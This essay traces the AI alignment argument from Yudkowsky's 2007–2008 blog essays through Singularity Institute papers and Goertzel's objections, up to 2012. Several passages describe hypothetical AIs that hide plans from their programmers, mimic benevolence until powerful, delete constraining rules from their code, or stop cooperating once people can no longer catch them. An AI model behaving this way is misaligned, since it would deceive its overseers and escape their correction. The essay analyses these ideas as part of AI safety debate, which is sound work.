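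The closest Yudkowsky came to a positive proposal was a way to keep an AI's goals stable. He noted that engineers already verified chips with 155 million transistors by guiding a computer through a formal proof, which another program then checked. An AI might verify changes to its own code in a similar way. He did not develop the idea, and it would not have helped with the smileys, since it would preserve a wrong goal too.

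The emails to Hibbard help explain why the remedy is missing. Hibbard wrote that he was sure Yudkowsky had not given up everything in the 2001 document. Yudkowsky replied that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information that he had worked out himself. He thought some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held, because it is "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right."

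## What did the blog essays of 2007 and 2008 add?

Three essays in the blog series that Yudkowsky began in 2007 deal with the mistaken belief that an instruction carries its full meaning with it. They are *Truly Part of You* and *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, both from November 2007, and *Ghosts in the Machine*, from June 2008. Bensinger's 2013 post names these three as its predecessors. The series contains no new design for a Friendly AI either.

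### Writing for people interested in bias

Yudkowsky recalls in *Overcoming Bias* that he posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009 on the blog of that name, which belonged to the economist Robin Hanson. The blog had about a quarter of a million page views a month. Its subject was human rationality, so readers did not have to care about AI. The blogger nameandnature (2008) recommended Yudkowsky's posts even to people who thought Friendly AI was silly.

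In *Why I'm Blooking* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that a formal paper took him about four months of full-time work because he kept rereading and adjusting it. He tried to finish a blog post in one to three hours, and planned to edit the posts into a book, which later appeared as *Rationality*.

The 2001 document had presented a design and defended it at length. On the blog, Yudkowsky kept having to explain other ideas first. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he said he had spent more than a month preparing one post on why no simple formula could sum up human values. He wrote about thirty others along the way, including the one about wishes. People he had talked to seemed to think that the wish "Get my mother out of that burning building!" contained all the motives behind a human rescue plan.

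When Yudkowsky published the long-delayed post as *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he added a note that the blog was not yet ready to discuss Friendly AI itself. He also blamed some of the confusion on his own use of the word "supergoal". He had meant a parent goal, from which other goals descend, but the word had led some people to look for one supreme goal that would generate all of ethics.

### The Outcome Pump

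In the essay on wishes, someone in a wheelchair watches a building burn while their elderly mother is inside. They own a device called an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the owner chooses heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The pump has no mind. Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that it resembles the plot device in his unfinished story.

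The owner can also favor some outcomes by writing a "future function", which gives each outcome a probability of causing a reset. Suppose heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Tails then survives 99 times as often as heads, so a fair coin lands tails with odds of 99 to 1. If an outcome is too improbable, the pump breaks down before producing it.

The pump does not accept English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. The owner therefore describes the rescue in steps:

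1. They hold up a photo of their mother's head and shoulders for the software to match.
2. They have it select everything connected to the head, so that it picks out her whole body.
3. They make a reset less likely the farther she is from the center of the building.

They press Enter. The gas main explodes and hurls her shattered body into the air, rapidly increasing its distance from the center.

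The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically makes a reset almost certain if anyone presses it, which should rule out any future that upsets the owner enough to press it. The owner reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on them first.

The button fails because the pump weights each future by its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of escaping a reset.

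| Future | Probability without the pump | Chance of escaping a reset | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor carries the mother to the street | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| An explosion throws her much farther, and the owner presses the button | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| An explosion throws her much farther, and a beam kills the owner first | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ |

Without the pump, the neighbor's rescue is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion and falling beam, but with it, the explosion and beam are 100 times as likely as the rescue. The button does what its designers specified, since the owner almost never presses it. But the penalty applies only to pressing the button, so a future in which the owner has reason to press it but doesn't carries no penalty. The programmer's satisfaction failed in the same way in the 2001 dialogue.

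The result also depends on how strongly the future function favors distance. If the explosion with the beam had a 10⁻⁷ chance of escaping a reset instead of 10⁻², its product would be 10⁻¹³, and the neighbor's rescue would be 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. An incomplete wish is therefore much less dangerous when the device changes the odds only slightly.

To rule out explosions, the owner could revise the wish so that a reset is almost certain if the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's example, the mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He imagined a longer version, in the legalistic style of the Open-Source Wish Project, that would also rule out crumbling walls and removing her body only after the fire had burned out.

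In 2001 Yudkowsky was tired of debates about wishes with endless subclauses. In this essay he explained why the subclauses never end. The pump's owner foresees that an explosion would kill their mother, decides they don't want that, and forbids explosions. The owner has given the pump one conclusion but not the values that led to it, so they must add another subclause for every new way the wish could go wrong.

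Those values include more than the mother's survival. The owner would also like her to be healthy and not traumatized, so rescue by a firefighter is better than rescue by a giant purple monster, though the monster is better than the fire. The owner would accept the family dog's death to save her, but would prefer to avoid it. Yudkowsky also asked whether her life would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it mattered if she had only eighteen months to live. He thought a finite description could cover all such judgments, but not a short one, and concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

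### Three classes of genie

Yudkowsky divided genies into three classes:

- **Genies that share the wisher's standards.** It is safe to tell such a genie to do whatever one should wish for, though it would do so without being told.
- **Genies for which no wish is safe.** The Outcome Pump belongs here, because it is powerful and does not share its owner's standards.
- **Genies that are not very powerful or intelligent.** Yudkowsky said little about these, but presumably they can't find or carry out the more destructive ways of granting a wish.

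A more powerful pump could use a nuclear weapon to move the mother farther from the building, or throw her out of the Solar System. A more intelligent genie might do something no human would think of. The wisher can't list the exceptions in advance, because they don't know which of their values the genie's method will violate.

People find this hard to see because they don't consider plans they would hate. A human rescuer might help or might pretend not to hear, but would not think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky compared this with the mistake of some early biologists, who considered only solutions they would have used themselves and so believed that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When researchers tried such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of young females.

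The argument shows only that a wisher cannot count on a good result; some wishes could still turn out well. A commenter on the essay questioned whether a safe genie would need to match its owner's standards exactly. A genie might misjudge whether someone would prefer 200 years of life with a 20% chance of a painful death or 201 years with a 21% chance, but that person would hardly mind the mistake. They would mind if it granted long life by turning them into a fungal colony, but a genie could easily predict that. This is a good reason to think small errors might be harmless if the genie is trying to satisfy its owner's preferences, which the pump is not.

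The pump has no beliefs about its owner, so it can neither misunderstand what they want nor know it and not care. The future function corresponds to U, the score for outcomes, in the earlier formula, but nothing corresponds to the AI's beliefs about its makers. The example therefore supports the claim that people can't easily specify what they want, as Yudkowsky said in a note he added in 2024, but it doesn't show what a mind that understood them would do.

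### Knowledge that can grow back

*Truly Part of You* appeared on November 21, 2007, a few days before the essay on wishes. In it, Yudkowsky recommended testing any piece of knowledge by asking whether you could work it out again if someone deleted it from your mind. A program that can add would pass this test, but one that only stores the statement that seven plus six is thirteen would fail, because a person would have to type the statement in again. Yudkowsky warned that it was dangerous to tell an AI facts that it could not learn for itself.

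The owner of the Outcome Pump does something similar by forbidding explosions. The prohibition is a stored answer, and the pump could not work it out again or extend it to falls from windows. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky wrote that only a person's morality reliably regenerates the decisions it would lead them to make. The "shapers" in his 2001 design were supposed to give an AI access to the causes of such decisions. In 2007 he still required this access but did not offer another way to provide it.

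But an AI could pass this test of knowledge without caring about people. If its knowledge of human values were deleted, it might recover that knowledge by studying humans, but the same research would not restore a deleted goal of acting on those values.

### No ghost in the machine

*Ghosts in the Machine* begins with a common objection to Friendly AI, that an AI able to edit its own code will remove any constraints on it. Yudkowsky had already answered this objection in his chapter on global risk. In the essay, he argued that the AI's decision to remove the constraints would have to come from the code it started with, or from what that code did with its inputs.

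He thought the objection came from imagining programming as giving orders to a person, a little ghost in the machine that reads the code and decides whether to follow it. He illustrated this with stories about programming students. One student's program read the number and price of some apples and carrots, printed the totals, and only then calculated them, so it always printed zeros. The student thought the right solution was obvious and the computer should have put the instructions in order.

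Yudkowsky answered that there is no such ghost: "The program is the AI." He had said almost the same about the AI that makes smileys in his 2006 draft, but here he applied it to every kind of good sense that people expect a machine to have on its own. If someone tells a computer chip to do whatever it wants, nothing happens, because nobody has built any wants into it.

An AI can still do things its programmers didn't foresee. Yudkowsky pointed out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played far better than the people who wrote it, but every move resulted from their code.

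A commenter replied that the student should have used a functional programming language, in which the computer can work out the order of the steps by finding which values depend on which others. The student's expectation was therefore reasonable for a different kind of system, but that system would meet it only because someone had written software to find those dependencies. Defining the correct order of steps for a shopping bill is also much easier than defining what a person means by a request.

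The same reasoning applies to the claim that an AI "would know what I meant". Suppose an AI correctly predicts that its programmers would hate a plan. What happens next depends on how the rest of the program uses that prediction:

- If the program uses it to estimate whether the programmers will interfere, the AI may hide the plan.
- If the program lowers the score of plans the programmers would hate, the AI may drop it.
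- If nothing in the program uses the prediction when choosing a plan, it has no effect.

In each case the AI knows the same thing about its programmers. Anyone who argues that it would know what they meant must still identify the code that makes it act on that knowledge. This question cannot arise in the Outcome Pump example, because the pump has no knowledge to act on.

Nine days later, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind would reject it. He thought this shocked people because they imagined that the ghost had a reasonable core that any valid argument could reach. Like Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this claim is only about possible minds.

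Yudkowsky limited his claim about the ghost. He wrote that the programmer's instructions are the only ghost present "at least at boot time", and he allowed for whatever the code later does with data from the AI's senses. An AI that learns could therefore acquire habits that nobody wrote by hand, perhaps including interpreting requests charitably. Whether it did would depend on the learning method and the data, and as Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories*, the same examples can teach different rules. Readers sometimes overlooked this limit. The 2015 post *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?* reports that many of them had cited the essay against the idea that a Friendly AI could have goals contrary to its programming.

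In the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, readers suggested what the missing code might do. One asked why an AI could not behave like an ordinary subordinate, who has a rough idea of what the boss wants and asks when in doubt. Another argued that a genie needs only the goal of interpreting instructions correctly, because it would then look for ambiguities and ask about them. This commenter thought the pump was a poor guide to AI, because an AI that could use language well enough to talk its way out of confinement should also be able to understand an order.

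Someone replied that an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it. That is true, but the commenter had proposed a goal that would supply the motivation. They disagreed more about how hard that goal would be to write. The commenter expected language to be simpler than language and morality together, while an opponent said that interpreting a request correctly requires a full model of the motives behind it. *Ghosts in the Machine* does not settle this, because it shows only that the goal has to come from somewhere.

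Yudkowsky was less careful in that discussion than in the essays. He told a reader that verbal instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe "if the AI did not already know what we wanted", and compared such an AI to a genie of the second class. But that genie differs from a safe one because it does not *share* the wisher's standards, and it could know them perfectly and still be unsafe. Anyone who took the comment literally would conclude that the problem was to teach an AI what people want.

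## How did Singularity Institute papers restate the argument from 2010 to 2012?

Between 2010 and 2012, writers at or close to the Singularity Institute restated the argument for academic readers, mostly in conference papers and book chapters. They mainly argued that intelligence does not make a machine kind and that people can't easily specify what they value. They usually mentioned only in passing whether the machine would understand its makers.

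### Gandhi and the pill

In the institute's 2010 overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and colleagues titled one section "Indifference, Not Malice". They dismissed the idea of a robot rebellion, as Yudkowsky had in 2001. They also repeated the 2008 essay's point about atoms, but applied it to energy, which a superintelligent AI might have a better use for than supporting human life.

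The overview also describes how an AI could end up with a goal indifferent to people even though no programmer wrote that goal down. AIs that developed under evolutionary pressure would come to value reproduction, and would put resources toward it before putting them toward people.

The authors also warned that unsafe AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful". An AI could hardly do this without knowing what people regard as benevolent, so the passage implies an AI that understands people and doesn't care. But the authors never said outright that it would know what its makers had meant.

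Their best-known example concerns why an agent keeps its goals. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he will probably refuse a pill that he knows will make him want to. They argued that most utility functions should likewise survive an AI's examination of itself. Yudkowsky had already used Gandhi and the pill separately. In 2001 he asked why Gandhi did not turn evil, and in the 2008 essay he said that he would refuse a murder pill himself.

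The conclusion holds only if the AI can correctly predict what a change to itself will do. Gandhi would swallow the pill if he thought it was aspirin. The authors took this problem seriously, because a self-improving AI might have to make a million changes to its code in a row without a catastrophic error. They hoped for strong guarantees about what the AI was *trying* to do, since computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic. Nobody can tell from inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones.

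The example also covers only changes that an agent considers and decides on. If an AI's goals shifted as a side effect of ordinary learning, it would have no chance to refuse the change.

Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that it was pointless to add "an extra conscience module" to hold an AI back from what it preferred, and that programmers had to find an AI that preferred to be Friendly. Such an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. Yudkowsky and colleagues did not want it to treat those values as final, because an AI built with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested telling the AI to do what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knows.

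This is consistent with the example of Gandhi, who keeps his values by refusing to change them, because the intended goal, like those of the 2001 design and the 2004 proposal, could stay fixed while the AI learned more about what it required. The overview describes this idea in a few lines and doesn't explain how to write such a goal.

### Could an indifferent AI become kind?

The Gandhi example suggests that an AI that starts out good would stay good, but also that an indifferent one would not grow kinder as it grew wiser. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, presented at a European conference on computing and philosophy, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways that intelligence might lead to benevolence. They found each insufficient, or unlikely to work in a highly intelligent AI unless people had designed it with benevolence in mind.

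The simplest reason for a superintelligence to be kind is that kindness benefits it. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarized a talk by Fox in which this "instrumental" benevolence depended on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. People may be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

An AI can lose its incentive to cooperate with people as it becomes more powerful, even if it understands them correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cooperating is worth 10 to the AI and seizing people's resources is worth 20, but people have a chance *p* of catching it and imposing a loss of 50. Seizing the resources is then worth 20 − 50*p*, so the AI cooperates only if *p* is above 0.2. As the AI becomes more powerful, *p* falls. The AI also needs people's help less, and if that help becomes worthless to it, it cooperates only if *p* is above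 0.4.

The AI might also acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, and keep it even when cheating would benefit it. This could be sensible if, for example, people could recognize the disposition and would deal only with AIs that had it. But then people must be able to tell a real disposition from a pretended one, and must have something to offer that the AI could not simply take.

The remaining route is for the AI to come to value human welfare for its own sake. Something like this seems to happen to people. A child who shares toys to avoid a scolding may grow into an adult who shares because other people matter. Fox and Shulman don't expect this in a powerful AI because starting to care about people would be a loss by an indifferent AI's present goals, which is the Gandhi pill example in reverse.

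That reply works best against a moral change that the AI would have to choose. The child never decided to acquire a new final goal, and might have resisted if told about the process in advance. Whether an AI could change in the same unplanned way depends on how its goals are stored and how it learns, which a general argument about superintelligence can't settle. But the title makes the suitably modest claim that superintelligence does not *imply* benevolence, so Fox and Shulman needed to show only that a superintelligence could lack it.

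Yudkowsky had often asked where an AI's good intentions were supposed to come from if nobody put them there. Fox and Shulman went through some answers a philosopher might give, which was useful for the argument that an AI would know what its makers meant and not care.

### Complex values and a powerful machine

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) discussed how to give an AI the right values. He wrote that people commonly respond to this problem either by proposing a simple design they believe will be enough or by replying that constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. He argued that the problem has a solution, but not a simple one, and recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and inherit them as a starting point for further reflection.

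This six-page conference version cites only nine works, several of them familiar from his earlier writing, including Hibbard's 2001 article, an email from Hibbard and a web collection of mistakes by programming students. "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", the longer version, states its thesis in its title. One reader of the LessWrong announcement of the same title found the paper "Mostly stuff we've heard before", though useful to have in one place.

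People in the same discussion disagreed more sharply about boredom. Yudkowsky had given boredom as an example of a value whose loss could ruin the future, as with the aliens who replay one perfect experience. A commenter objected that efficient optimizers do exhibit boredom while most of the possibilities before them are unexplored, since repeating themselves would waste effort. Someone asked whether that was like saying that an efficient optimizer experiences hunger whenever it needs to eat to live.

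The commenter was right that an AI without human feelings could still have reasons to seek variety. But those reasons last only until it is confident that it has found the best experience. After that, it has no reason to stop repeating the experience, whereas a person would still want a change. In the terms of the 2001 document, variety is a subgoal for the AI but a supergoal for a person. That difference is enough to produce the future Yudkowsky feared, however much the AI knows about human boredom.

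A different chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", dealt with why the AI's goals would matter so much. Luke Muehlhauser of the institute wrote it with Salamon, following an extended abstract with nearly the same title, *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011). The abstract set out to sketch what assumptions would make an intelligence explosion plausible, what evidence supported them and why it mattered, beginning with precedents for radical speed-ups. Muehlhauser invited comments on the chapter on LessWrong while it was under peer review, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, and linked to a preprint in March 2012.

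The chapter's reasons are mainly about AI progress, so they support the argument indirectly. If machines never far surpassed people, someone could repair an AI that had the wrong goal. In a companion chapter, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm cite this one for the view that giving an AI our goals before it outgrows our control may be the only lasting solution. Their own chapter is about what those goals would be.

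### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) began by replacing the word "intelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They did this because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as carefulness and modesty, and so expect a more intelligent machine to have more of them. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than humans, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain the link between IQ and crime.

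They then asked readers to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that says it will return in fifty years. By then, someone must have prepared a consistent set of moral principles, covering every possible situation, for it to enforce throughout the universe. If nobody has, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone tells it and enforce that theory until the end of time, with no exceptions and no second chance.

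Muehlhauser and Helm described a "Golem Genie" with two properties, both of which they thought a machine superoptimizer would have. "Superpower" means it can reshape reality, and so will reach its goals by efficient methods that people don't expect. "Literalness" means it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values", and so acts in ways that violate what feels like common sense.

Muehlhauser and Helm used the genie to draw on an old pattern in philosophy, in which someone proposes a moral theory, someone else finds a case where it gives a repugnant answer, and the theory's defenders revise it until the next counterexample. This does no harm in a seminar, but with the genie due back in fifty years, every counterexample describes something that might happen to the whole universe. They called their cases "intuition pumps", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for stories that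 draw out an intuition, and did not present them as proofs.

### What it would do with each theory

Hedonistic utilitarianism holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. A machine told to maximize pleasure might fill its surroundings with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating a single blissful experience.

A more exact definition of pleasure changes the form of the disaster but doesn't prevent it. Muehlhauser and Helm cited research that describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine that aimed to maximize this gloss could use drugs or surgery to add as much of it as possible to everything people feel, or to one easily arranged sensation, such as lying still on the ground. If the definition covered any reward signal, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and set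 each one's signal to the highest number it could hold.

Negative utilitarianism, on which the aim is to minimize suffering, has a quicker solution. The machine painlessly kills everyone, and nobody suffers again.

Muehlhauser and Helm argued that a machine built to satisfy people's desires would probably do better by changing those desires than by fulfilling them, although the goal sounds safer because it leaves people to say what they want. People's preferences are inconsistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will wish for something else whatever they get. People's desires also conflict. If two people both want to own the same house outright, the machine can satisfy only one of them, unless it rewires them both to want only to lie on the ground. This argument extends the 2001 scene with the satisfied programmer to everyone and adds reasons from economics.

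Muehlhauser and Helm next considered rules, which may conflict with one another or fail to cover a case. If the programmers place a rule outside the machine's goals, the rule becomes an obstacle to those goals, and the machine might delete it from its code or build another machine without it. This is why Yudkowsky and colleagues had rejected the conscience module. If the rule is part of the machine's goals, the programmers must define its terms, and "do not harm humans" requires a definition of harm. Defining harm as pain raises the same problem as pleasure did.

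The last approach was to let the machine learn morality from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm repeated the objection Yudkowsky had made to Hibbard, and illustrated it with Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version of the story of the army's tank detector.

Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they could not show that every moral theory would fail. They listed more than a dozen that they had no room to discuss, including several kinds of consequentialism, virtue ethics and contractarianism, and invited readers to apply the "machine superoptimizer test" to these themselves.

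The test has two limits that this invitation does not mention. First, it relies on our reaction to the result, and a convinced hedonist could accept the universe of blissful little minds and call that reaction a prejudice. Second, it assumes that the machine pursues its principles everywhere and as far as possible, and some of the horror comes from that assumption rather than from the theory. A machine with a narrower job might do less damage with the same imperfect definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm could reply that they were concerned with machines nobody could stop, whose goals would determine the scale of the result.

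### Does this golem understand?

In 2001, Yudkowsky described a golem that polished a dish until it was paper-thin because it could not tell a good reading of its orders from a bad one. Muehlhauser and Helm mention the same dish, crediting a novel by Terry Pratchett, but their golem fails because it carries out the theory it is given with great precision and the theory is wrong, not because it chooses a reading at random. More intelligence would help Yudkowsky's golem find the sensible reading, but Muehlhauser and Helm's would use it to find more extreme ways of maximizing pleasure.

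It is less clear whether the Golem Genie knows what people wanted. Saying that it "recognizes" only precise specifications could mean that it can't understand a vaguer wish, or that it understands the wish and ignores it. The second reading fits the story better, because a genie that can follow a moral theory when someone explains it, and can redesign the universe to match, could presumably work out that the person was hoping for something else.

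Muehlhauser and Helm do not say so, and some of their material points the other way. A footnote quotes Marvin Minsky's 1984 warning that we may learn too late that our servants have "misinterpreted" our goals. The Dreyfus passage ends with the lesson that a network will generalize as people do only if it *understands* the world in the same commonsense way. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute literalness to the absence of "common sense", which they describe as a set of psychological adaptations that an artificial mind may lack. In ordinary use, common sense includes both knowing that the boss doesn't want the dish polished away and being disposed to act accordingly, and a machine could have the knowledge without the disposition.

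Two other passages come closer to describing indifference. One says that a machine's power to achieve its goals does not suggest that it "will be amenable to moral argument". This is the chapter's shortest statement of the idea, but it concerns moral arguments, not what the programmers had meant. The other passage compares the machine to a lawyer who exploits loopholes. Such a lawyer usually knows what the legislators intended, and the chapter says the machine could "circumvent the intentions of such rules" with far worse results.

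They also wrote that a superoptimizer need not have "understanding" in the sense of the philosopher John Searle, who distinguished grasping a meaning from manipulating symbols correctly. This didn't affect their argument, since the machine would be dangerous either way. But the distinction matters to anyone who doubts that a superintelligent machine could be so literal-minded, who could finish the chapter thinking that the institute expected such a machine to misunderstand plain English.

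### From moral theories to brains

In the second half of their chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm turned to psychology for evidence that did not depend on intuitions. They described an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, who showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the man to explain his choice, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the other photograph instead. Few of the men noticed. The rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made, and one said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had actually picked was solemn.

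The authors took this and similar findings to show that people infer their own desires, often wrongly, much as they infer other people's. They reported that moral judgments shift with influences such as the smell of fresh bread. They also cited brain research suggesting that several systems assign value at once. One repeats whatever worked before, even when the new situation barely resembles the old one, while another works toward an outcome the person has in mind.

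This is better evidence than the genie that people can't write down what they want, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could find out. A machine that could study brains in detail might learn more about our values than we can by looking inward, and the chapter's remedy depends on something like this. The chapter favors "ideal preference" theories, which hold that what is good for people is what they would want if they were better informed and had more of the desires they wish to have. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, so an ideal preference theory might disregard her desire for cake. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a theory of this kind, and the chapter groups it with the work of philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

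Muehlhauser and Helm also suggested that if the brain's goal-directed system turned out to be more consistent than people's behavior, researchers might extract a utility function from it and treat the influence of the other systems as error. They called this only a preliminary step. It also needs a defense, since it assumes that the goal-directed system, rather than habit, represents what the person wants.

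In an academic setting, the argument reached readers who could answer it in print. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues followed many chapters with short responses, including Jordi Vallverdú's to Muehlhauser and Helm and Robin Hanson's to Muehlhauser and Salamon. The chapter on machine ethics has a bibliography of more than six pages, and a philosopher could dispute its account of desire without having read the blog.

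The paper has no equivalent of the AI that hears its programmer say he was misunderstood and answers "So what?" It also doesn't discuss the mechanisms in the 2001 design that were meant to make an AI defer to its programmers' intentions, though it cites the design document in passing on the difficulties of the task. Near the end, it lists questions for future research, including how to put extrapolated values into a machine's goal system and how to be confident that they would stay there as the machine improved itself.

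## What did AGI researchers object between 2010 and 2012, and what were they told?

While the institute was restating its argument for academics, several people who wanted to build AGI disputed it in public. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang agreed that AGI might endanger humanity, but they rejected the institute's view that a goal written at the start directs everything an AI does, however much it learns. Richard Loosemore attacked the idea that a superintelligent machine could interpret an instruction absurdly.

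Goertzel was closer to the institute than most of its critics were. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. He also had the title of director of research at the institute for a while, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. He was still an advisor in October 2010, when commenters on his blog told him that OpenCog would kill everyone if it succeeded. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of an AGI's safety was "committing the Holocaust".

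### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered these commenters. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the belief that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but didn't think anyone had shown that it was likely to. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument, so he put one together himself:

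1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff would very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

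Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted these premises. He found the first one reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage an AGI from crushing other beings. He agreed much less with the others. He considered human values fairly robust because they had changed throughout history and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong opinion about the odds in the fourth premise because they would depend on features of AGIs not yet built.

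His point about history does not quite answer the institute's claim that values are fragile. The values of ancient Romans and modern Canadians differ greatly, but both groups get bored, love their children and dislike pain. The institute worried about a mind that lacks one of these shared traits, and the history of human values contains no such case.

None of Goertzel's four premises concerns what the AGI would understand. He treated the argument as one about odds, based on how many kinds of mind there are and how quickly one might take over. The claim that an AI could know what its makers meant and not care supports the fourth premise, because it means that a machine with a faulty goal cannot be relied on to correct that goal as it grows wiser. Goertzel left this claim out, perhaps because people at the institute were more likely to talk to him about random minds.

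### Raising an AGI instead of proving it safe

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof applies to a mathematical computer, but a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists keep revising. A proof also needs an exactly defined goal, and he did not think anyone knew how to define "safety" or "Friendliness" that precisely. He suspected that any powerful AGI with realistic computing resources would be unpredictable to some degree. His own design for a self-modifying AGI, called GOLEM, might keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

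Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that human values are complex, but thought the best way to pass them on to an AGI was probably to interact with it in real life. His reason was that people know their values mostly through habits, empathy and memories of particular events, and can put only a small part of them into words. He proposed building early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying how their ethics developed along with their thinking. Once researchers had a theory based on the results, humanity could decide whether to build something more powerful, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and keep dangerous technologies in check.

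He admitted that this method offered no guarantee. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) made the same concession, but argued that people could still make a good outcome more likely without either holding AGI back or plunging recklessly ahead. Goertzel also thought that waiting did harm, since people were dying of diseases that an advanced AGI could help cure. He summed this up by saying that those who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries were killing his grandmother.

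In early 2012 Ben Goertzel debated Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director of the Singularity Institute, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Goertzel recalled an exchange from a course he and his father had taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer from the institute, had told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she said that a mind picked at random had almost no chance of being Friendly.

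Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked Friendly and a roughly human-like way of thinking, though it would tend to act on its goals more rationally than people do. People would then raise it in a caring way and make it part of society. As he remembered it, Salamon fell back on saying that there was still some risk and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with several others from the institute, including Yudkowsky.

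This is a good answer to the argument from random minds. Most random arrangements of steel would not make a bridge, but we can infer very little from that about the bridges engineers design and test. Yudkowsky himself had made a similar point about computer chips in his 2008 essay.

The institute had a better objection to Goertzel's plan, which Muehlhauser did not raise in the dialogue. A caring upbringing might not expose a faulty goal like the one in Yudkowsky's smile example, because a young AGI with the wrong values could have good reason to behave well. Goertzel might have answered that studying many early systems would show whether their values held up as they became more capable, but that would work only if some of them visibly went wrong while people could still correct them.

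Muehlhauser largely accepted the complaint that the institute had not made its case. Goertzel wanted the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said he would try to formalize the arguments, then write up clear ones for whatever he still believed. More than ten years after *Creating Friendly AI*, he also said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction".

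Muehlhauser offered his new chapter with Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", as a start. Goertzel mostly agreed with it, but complained that it made a weaker claim than the one he kept hearing from people at the institute. The chapter said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value", whereas they told him that it almost certainly would. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 60% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 60% chance that a hard takeoff without a proof would end in disaster. The chance of disaster by this route is then 36%, which is a good reason to worry but does not make disaster almost certain.

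### Can a clever machine have a stupid goal?

The two men disagreed most sharply about what goals a highly intelligent machine could have. In his own work, Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which doesn't limit what the goals are. By that definition, a machine could be brilliant and still aim to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. But the goal seemed stupid to him, and "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos".

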